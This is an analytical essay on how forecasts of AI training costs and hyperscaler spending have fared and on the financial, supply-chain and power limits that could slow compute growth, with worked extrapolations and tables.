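Training compute still reached some of the milestones in these posts, even though it grew more slowly than the trend. Carey calculated that the trend would take about 3.5 years to reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, his middle estimate for simulating a human brain through 18 years of life. Grok 4 nearly reached it after seven years. The 2019 commentary used a lower estimate for the brain, about 10²⁵ FLOP, and predicted a project of that size within five years even if growth slowed. Because this forecast didn't depend on the steep trend, it succeeded,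 with GPT-4 passing 10²⁵ FLOP after four years.

A reader of the commentary doubted that the supply of computing was fixed, arguing that the industry would build more chip factories if a new use for processors attracted enough money. Sales of AI chips since 2023 have borne this out.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, made the cost argument in more detail. They priced computation at Google's cloud rates and extended the 3.4-month trend line in the table above. On that trend, the largest model would cost $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026.

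Cheaper chips would barely delay the last date. It would move to November 2026 if the price of computation halved every four years, and to May 2027 if the price halved every two years.

The supply of chips implied a similar deadline. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI processors went into data centers each year. By the end of 2025, training a single model on the trend would take all of them three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year.

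A paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) correctly concluded that the growth trend in training computation would break within two or three years and might have broken already. But it also expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computation. Three and a half years later, Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3. CSET made a similar mistake in a later paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, which correctly noted that growth in training computation had slowed since the 2010s but added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing too.

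Lohn and Musser were more accurate when they estimated what a particular model would need instead of extrapolating the trend. They estimated that a future GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. The actual GPT-4 used about half that computation and cost $40 million to $79 million, depending on how the cost is calculated.

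Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, repeated the extrapolation with the slower trend. According to Meyer, he warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one training run could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. By a rough calculation, training costs would exceed US GDP in late 2035 if they tripled every year from GPT-4's $40 million and the economy grew 4 percent a year in current dollars. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year instead, they would exceed it in 2039.

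Heim gave this as a reason to expect the trend to break. He told Meyer that a model would need to be very capable to justify spending even 1 percent of GDP on a single training run. He gave this warning a year after Lohn and Musser's paper, but his date for the crossing is about nine years later than theirs, mostly because he assumed slower growth.

### Spending forecasts since 2023

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. The most expensive final training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, at $490 million, so by that measure his forecast was much too high. The forecast looks better when measured by the purchase price of the hardware, since xAI's Colossus held over $7 billion of equipment by June 2025.

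*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. As of December 2026, no published estimate of a run's cost is that high, though an undisclosed run may already have cost that much.

Another, longer projection by Epoch AI from the same period estimated that the most expensive training run would cost $140 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "a naive extrapolation" in an interview with Meyer. To reach that figure, the cost would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, but published estimates have not risen since then.

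Forecasts of total investment have been too low. The economic policy institute Bruegel (2024) estimated that the world's AI hardware could cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. If the four largest hyperscalers meet their plans for 2026, their capital expenditure will total about $1.4 trillion in three years. That total includes spending on things other than AI hardware, but it excludes every other company.

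Bruegel's forecast for individual models shows how much the starting point can matter. Bruegel put the cost of training a frontier model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024, a 5.7-fold increase each year. But Carey put AlphaGo Zero's final run, also in 2017, at about $3 million, and growth from that figure to Bruegel's 2024 figure is only about 1.8-fold a year. Bruegel expected costs in the billions by 2030, which is close to what the slower rate gives, while its own 5.7-fold rate would give almost $7 trillion.

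Financial analysts also underestimated investment in 2026, though the year isn't over. They expected the five largest hyperscalers to invest somewhat less than Epoch AI's simple exponential extrapolation predicted, and the companies have since raised their plans to about the extrapolated level.

The chip industry's forecasters made a larger error. In December 2025, WSTS forecast 2026 chip sales at little more than half the current forecast.

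### Forecasts of AI progress and revenue

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of results with a wider set of recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

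| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes with 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

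Todd had been more bullish than most forecasters on both tests. He attributes his underestimates to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the speedup was temporary. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so models can still score very low on a test shortly before they master it.

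Most of these results concern what AI can do, so they are weak evidence about the shape of spending curves. A test score can't follow a hyperbola for long because it can't exceed 100 percent. Revenue is the most relevant row, and the superforecasters' revenue forecasts were wrong by months rather than years. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

One steep forecast has come close. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI that speeds up its own development until it surpasses humans in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, at which a year of progress in the scenario takes about a year and a half. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026.

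However, the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Someone who rejected the whole scenario as too steep would have made a worse forecast than someone who delayed everything in it by half.

### Why the cost deadlines came too early

Carey's calculation has a simple form:

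years left = ln(spending limit / current cost) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The calculation takes its growth factor from the trend it is meant to cast doubt on. If growth slows, the deadline comes later. The next table repeats the calculation from July 2018, starting at Carey's $10 million, with his rates and two slower ones.

| Growth in cost per year | Reaches $20 billion | Reaches $200 billion |
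|---|---|---|
| 7.7-fold (Carey's faster case) | early 2022 | mid-2023 |
| 5.2-fold (Carey's slower case) | early 2023 | mid-2024 |
| 3-fold | mid-2025 | mid-2027 |
| 2.4-fold | early 2027 | late 2029 |

The cost argument shows that growth at a particular rate must end by a particular date, which is a narrower conclusion than many readers drew. Growth may slow before then and not reach the limit until years later, so predicting when growth itself will end also requires predicting its rate.

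Spending limits can also rise. Carey based his limit on research budgets of about $20 billion in 2018. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one project. Amazon won't spend it all on a single model, but the increase shows how quickly a company's budget can grow when investors expect large profits.

A higher limit matters more when growth is slow. Raising it tenfold postpones the deadline by little more than a year at Carey's rates, but by 2.6 years if costs grow 2.4-fold a year. Because Lohn and Musser assumed fast growth, they got nearly the same date even when they greatly changed their assumptions about prices and chip supply. Their result was sensitive only to the growth rate, which had already fallen.

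Individual training runs still haven't reached the limits Carey estimated. Including a typical allowance for experiments, Grok 4 cost about $1.1 billion, roughly a twentieth of what he thought a company could afford.

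## What stops the curves as budgets approach industrial scale

If a leading AI developer's computing bill kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed the output of the US economy in about 2031. Growth must slow before then. A shortage of cash, customers, chips or electricity could slow it years earlier.

### How long the curves could run

The dates in this section are calculated arithmetically and are not forecasts. Anthropic's computing bill is running at close to $40 billion a year and has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* list US GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate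 of 6.2 percent in the third quarter. That brings it to about $33 trillion, or about 825 times Anthropic's bill.

Fourfold annual growth means a doubling every six months, and 825-fold growth takes 9.7 doublings. If the economy also grows 5 percent a year, the bill passes GDP in the summer of 2031.

If the doubling time started at six months and shrank by 0.1 year every year, growth would be hyperbolic, and after t years the bill would have doubled 10 × ln(5 / (5 − t)) times. It would pass GDP after a little over three years, in late 2029, and the formula would reach infinity in 2031.

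| Share of US GDP | Date at fourfold growth | Date if the doubling time also shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | early 2028 | end of 2027 |
| 10% | end of 2029 | start of 2029 |
| 100% | summer of 2031 | late 2029 |

If the limit is 1 percent of GDP, the two curves reach it less than three months apart. Even if the limit is all of GDP, they reach it less than two years apart. Both curves must fail within about five years, so a forecaster gains more from studying the limit than from deciding which curve fits the past.

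Hyperscalers' capital spending grows more slowly but starts higher. The four largest plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, equal to 2.2 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. If their spending grew 1.7-fold a year, it would exceed US GDP in 2034.

### Operating cash flow

Epoch AI compared capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. Since GPT-4's release, capital expenditure had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. In June 2026, Epoch AI extended both trends and found that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter.

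The third-quarter accounts support this. The table shows Epoch AI's projected crossing dates and the free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | before June 2026 | – |
| Amazon | around June 2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
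| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Even without Oracle, the companies together spent about $26 billion more than they took in. Alphabet's cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's a year earlier. Some of the causes were temporary: Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of TPUs, which it now sells to customers. Late deliveries improved Microsoft's figure by reducing its investment to about $45 billion from the planned $50 billion.

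A company can keep investing when its free cash flow is negative. All five companies were still profitable in June, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But savings or outside money must fund any further growth in spending, and the amount needed rises quickly. The next table assumes that capital expenditure and cash flow cross at $800 billion a year, close to the current level, and that capital expenditure then keeps growing at 70 percent a year and cash flow at 23 percent.

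| Years after the crossing | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | none |
| 1 | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 3 | $3.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. To recover, their operating cash flow would have to grow faster than capital expenditure for a while, so the 70 percent trend would probably have to end.

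### Borrowing

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is around 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, which implies a total of about $3.8 trillion a year. Filling the gap in the table above with bonds would take 29 percent of that total after two years and 64 percent after three.

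Borrowing on this scale can raise its own cost. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that AI investment may be pushing up global real interest rates. Government bond yields are already near two-decade highs in several advanced economies.

Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't stop companies from buying chips, because chips have to pay for themselves quickly. On equipment paid off over five years, a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 8 percent increases the yearly payment by only about 8 percent. A greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and these qualities make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

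Besides bonds, hyperscalers have promised $822 billion of future lease payments that they have not yet recorded on their balance sheets, according to PIMCO, a large bond investor. That is up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's broader total of just over $4 trillion, which includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Most of these promises fall due over many years. They make spending harder to cut if demand is lower than expected, and they leave less room for new borrowing.

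Companies can also sell shares, but shareholders have become warier. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after its third-quarter results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12 percent, their largest one-day drop ever. Alphabet's advertising revenue also missed expectations, so spending was not the only reason.

### Revenue and the share of the economy

Borrowing only postpones the need for revenue. Companies plan to invest $740 billion in 2026. To recover that over five years at 7 percent interest, they would need to earn about $180 billion a year from it after electricity and staff costs. Buildings last longer than five years, so the true figure is somewhat lower. But if investment grows 70 percent a year, the revenue needed to repay it will eventually grow just as fast.

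Cloud revenue is growing quickly, but more slowly than capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google. Together the three businesses took in about $110 billion, up roughly 56 percent on a year earlier. Capital expenditure by the four largest hyperscalers rose 84 percent to more than $210 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The comparison is imperfect, because cloud revenue includes much that isn't AI and excludes what Meta earns from better-targeted advertising.

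Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026 and about $65 billion in September. From May to September, it grew at a rate of about 2.6-fold a year. If revenue kept growing at that rate while the computing bill grew fourfold a year, the bill would exceed revenue in a little over a year, even before salaries and other costs.

Developers must also commit to capacity before they know how much they will need. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much hurts a developer's profit margins, while buying too little loses it customers. A wrong guess costs more the larger the commitment is relative to current revenue.

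Nobody knows what share of the economy investors would put into AI, but financial analysts' forecasts imply a fairly low one. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth through 2030. If US GDP grew 5 percent a year, spending in 2030 would be about 3 percent of GDP. If spending grew 70 percent a year from 2026, it would reach $6.5 trillion in 2030, or 16 percent of GDP. That is nearly the share that all US private investment, including housing, takes up today.

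These forecasts may well be too low again. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Still, at 70 percent growth, correcting an error of that size would postpone the limit by less than a year.

### Why financing could stretch further

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on growth. It studies a $50 billion building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly the full amount, and they made many of those commitments before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

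About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion is for five data centers. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and subleases the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

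Broadcom does not support the remaining $4.5 billion of the TPU debt, so its lenders depend on Anthropic and on the resale value of the equipment. They charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected loan, which is $24 billion. Part of this difference is because the protected lenders also get repaid first, so Broadcom's support saves at most $660 million a year on that loan, which is small compared with Anthropic's computing bill.

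Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. At the price of the first gigawatt, that would cost about $690 billion.

This is good evidence that lenders will provide far more than a developer's current yearly revenue, but it doesn't show that they would finance fourfold growth for long. The debt was about 5.5 times Anthropic's yearly revenue when it announced the program. Even if lenders always accepted that ratio, debt could grow only as fast as revenue.

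Guarantees also depend on the guarantor's finances. Google's parent company now spends more than it takes in. If Anthropic could no longer pay, demand for TPUs would probably be low too, so Google and Broadcom would have to honor their guarantees when their own AI sales were weak.

The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, takes the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck. These companies rent out AI computing and are much smaller than the hyperscalers. Both views could be right, because lending to a data center is safer when Google backs it.

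### What happens when budgets stop rising

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) worked out how much growth in computing would remain once budgets stopped rising. He compared the largest systems used to train AI models.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
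| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (extrapolated) | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 (extrapolated) | – | – | $770 billion |

Computing speed grows about 3.55-fold a year in this series. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly 1.4-fold of that, and bigger budgets for the rest. Nesov thought a $140 billion system was barely plausible and a $770 billion one probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

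If budgets stay at $140 billion, only cheaper hardware can make training systems faster, so growth in their speed drops to 1.4-fold a year. Speed would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold rise would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

Several readers replied that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink once demand grew more slowly. One estimated that this would cut data center costs by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov answered that even a 60 percent cut would save only 2.8 of the 22 years, because margins can disappear only once. If competition removed them before 2029, the extra computing would arrive during the boom and make the later slowdown look sharper.

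Another reader estimated growth from the supply side. If factories made 1.3 times as much AI hardware each year and each unit became 1.2 times as efficient, computing would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov reached about the same rate by assuming that budgets rise 10 percent a year and keeping the 1.4-fold gain from cheaper hardware. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold rise would take until 2045 instead of 2050. Both still expected growth to be about a third as fast as before, measured on a logarithmic scale.

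Another objection is that the slowdown could be worse if chip sales stopped growing, because research budgets would stop growing too. Hardware might then no longer improve 1.4-fold a year, as in the feedback model once investment reaches its ceiling. Nesov replied that research funded by the current boom will take years to reach the market, which could keep hardware improving into the 2030s.

The dates now look less reliable than the reasoning. Nesov's estimate of long-run budgets assumed companies could afford about $80 billion of capital expenditure a year, but Amazon now plans $220 billion. AI revenue has also grown greatly since he wrote. A $140 billion system in 2028 now looks much more affordable, although $770 billion is still more than the four largest hyperscalers together plan to spend in 2026.

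The same calculation gives a milder slowdown for the whole AI chip market. Computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. If spending on chips stopped rising, the doubling time for computing power sold would lengthen from about nine months to 21.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Even with enough money, developers have to wait for what they buy. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long they wait at each level of investment.

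| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

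Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they can't be sure it will earn enough. Epoch AI expects them to fund one step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. As the steps take longer, growth slows, even if every investment pays off.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

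Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, but it can be delayed by five years because the delay builds up over several rounds of investment. Suppose that each round increases computing 2.2-fold and used to take one year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so if each tenfold increase adds a year to the wait, each round takes about four months longer than the one before. The rounds then take 1 year 4 months, 1 year 8 months, 2 years and so on, and five of them take about ten years instead of five.

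This is the reverse of Solomonoff's ever shorter doublings. If waits keep lengthening in this way, growth becomes slower than exponential.

The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the effect could be half as large, which by the same arithmetic would move the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2033. It also notes that developers could keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

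So far, longer waits have not slowed OpenAI's spending. It was spending $13 billion a year in mid-2025, and 2.2-fold growth would have raised that to about $29 billion a year by mid-2026. Instead, it plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. A developer can avoid most of the wait by renting computers that another company ordered earlier, as Anthropic did with xAI's data centers. The leading developers could rent more this way, because they probably use less than half of all AI computing, according to Epoch AI.

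But that room will run out. If a developer uses 10 percent of the world's AI computing and its computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, it would need all of the world's AI computing in just under five years.

Late construction has already reduced spending slightly. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

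### Power, packaging and memory

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. At that price, a trillion-dollar cluster would need 26 gigawatts. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average, so the cluster would need about 5 percent of the country's electricity. Spending the equivalent of US GDP on data centers would add about 870 gigawatts of demand. Large US power plants, most of which supply less than one gigawatt each, have taken two to six years to build.

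Stanford course material identifies electricity as the current bottleneck. It puts annual growth at 15 percent for energy capacity, 45 percent for chip production and 310 percent for demand, and concludes that the supply of computing can grow only 15 percent a year. That estimate is too pessimistic for the next few years, because newer chips do more computing per watt and AI can take electricity from other uses. OpenAI's electrical capacity has roughly tripled each year. But AI's share of the electricity supply can't grow forever, and once it stops growing, only new power plants and more efficient chips can provide more computing.

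Advanced packaging joins processors and stacks of high-speed memory into one unit. Manufacturers can't ship a finished AI chip without it, however many processors they have made. Intel, for example, said shortages of packaging, memory and other components held back its shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

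Once shortages of packaging and memory ease, factory capacity could become the next limit on AI chip production. A reader of Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI chips used only 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced production. On that estimate, AI could take over capacity from phones and other products as fast as packaging and memory allowed. The reader expected AI chip production to grow about 1.65-fold a year. At that rate, it would use all of TSMC's current advanced capacity in five or six years, and further growth would depend entirely on new factories. Another reader expected factory capacity to become a limit sooner, around 2028.

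Memory is already scarce. Only three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and the investment bank Jefferies expects the shortage to give them unprecedented power over prices, as New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports. Jefferies also points out that manufacturers can no longer rely on Moore's law to increase output.

When supply is short, higher spending mostly raises prices. If output rises η (eta) percent when the price rises 1 percent, doubling spending multiplies output by 2^(η/(1+η)), and the rest of the increase goes to higher prices.

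| η | Extra output when spending doubles | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (very scarce) | 15% | 74% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 (plentiful) | 74% | 15% |

Scarcity can also offset progress in chip design. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and uses the same components, but the price of memory, which made up 63 percent of the old chip's component cost, has doubled. The new chip's components then cost 63 percent more, so performance per dollar of components improves by only 23 percent.

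This weakens the feedback from investment to cheaper computing. The owners of scarce factories may invest their extra profit in new capacity, which would lower prices, but only after the roughly two years it takes to upgrade a factory or the four or five it takes to build one.

### What could move the limits

AI revenue is the limit with the best evidence. Nesov reasoned that a technology mildly useful to everyone might earn its leading company about $100 billion a year, judging by today's technology giants. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that level by July 2026. If AI could do a large share of human work, he added, its market would instead be part of the tens of trillions of dollars that the world pays workers each year.

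Even with a market that large, the current growth could not last long. A computing budget of $40 billion that quadruples every year reaches $10 trillion in about four years. Each further tenfold rise in what investors can afford extends the growth by only 1.7 years.

Faster economic growth would help even less. If AI made US GDP grow 30 percent a year instead of 5, Anthropic's bill would still pass GDP in 2032, only about a year later than with 5 percent growth. The faster growth could sustain high investment for much longer, but only if investment grew far more slowly than fourfold a year.

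AI could also help engineers design better chips, but there is little sign yet that this has changed the trend. Through the end of 2025, the cost-effectiveness of AI chips was improving at about its average pace since 2016.

Better chip design may also offer only limited help. One of Nesov's readers estimated that transistor density grows about 1.25-fold a year, while better design makes each transistor about 1.1 times as productive a year. If AI doubled the pace of design improvements, performance per area would grow about 1.51-fold a year instead of 1.38-fold. To do much more, AI would have to speed up manufacturing research as well.

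Epoch AI suggests that robots could speed up construction and AI systems could improve project designs, but it calls both ideas very speculative. xAI provides better evidence that construction times can shrink. It built its first Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, without advanced robots, and could fill it with chips that existing factories were already making. New chip factories take longer to build. TSMC expected construction of its Arizona plant to take around three years, and permits can add several more years to such projects.
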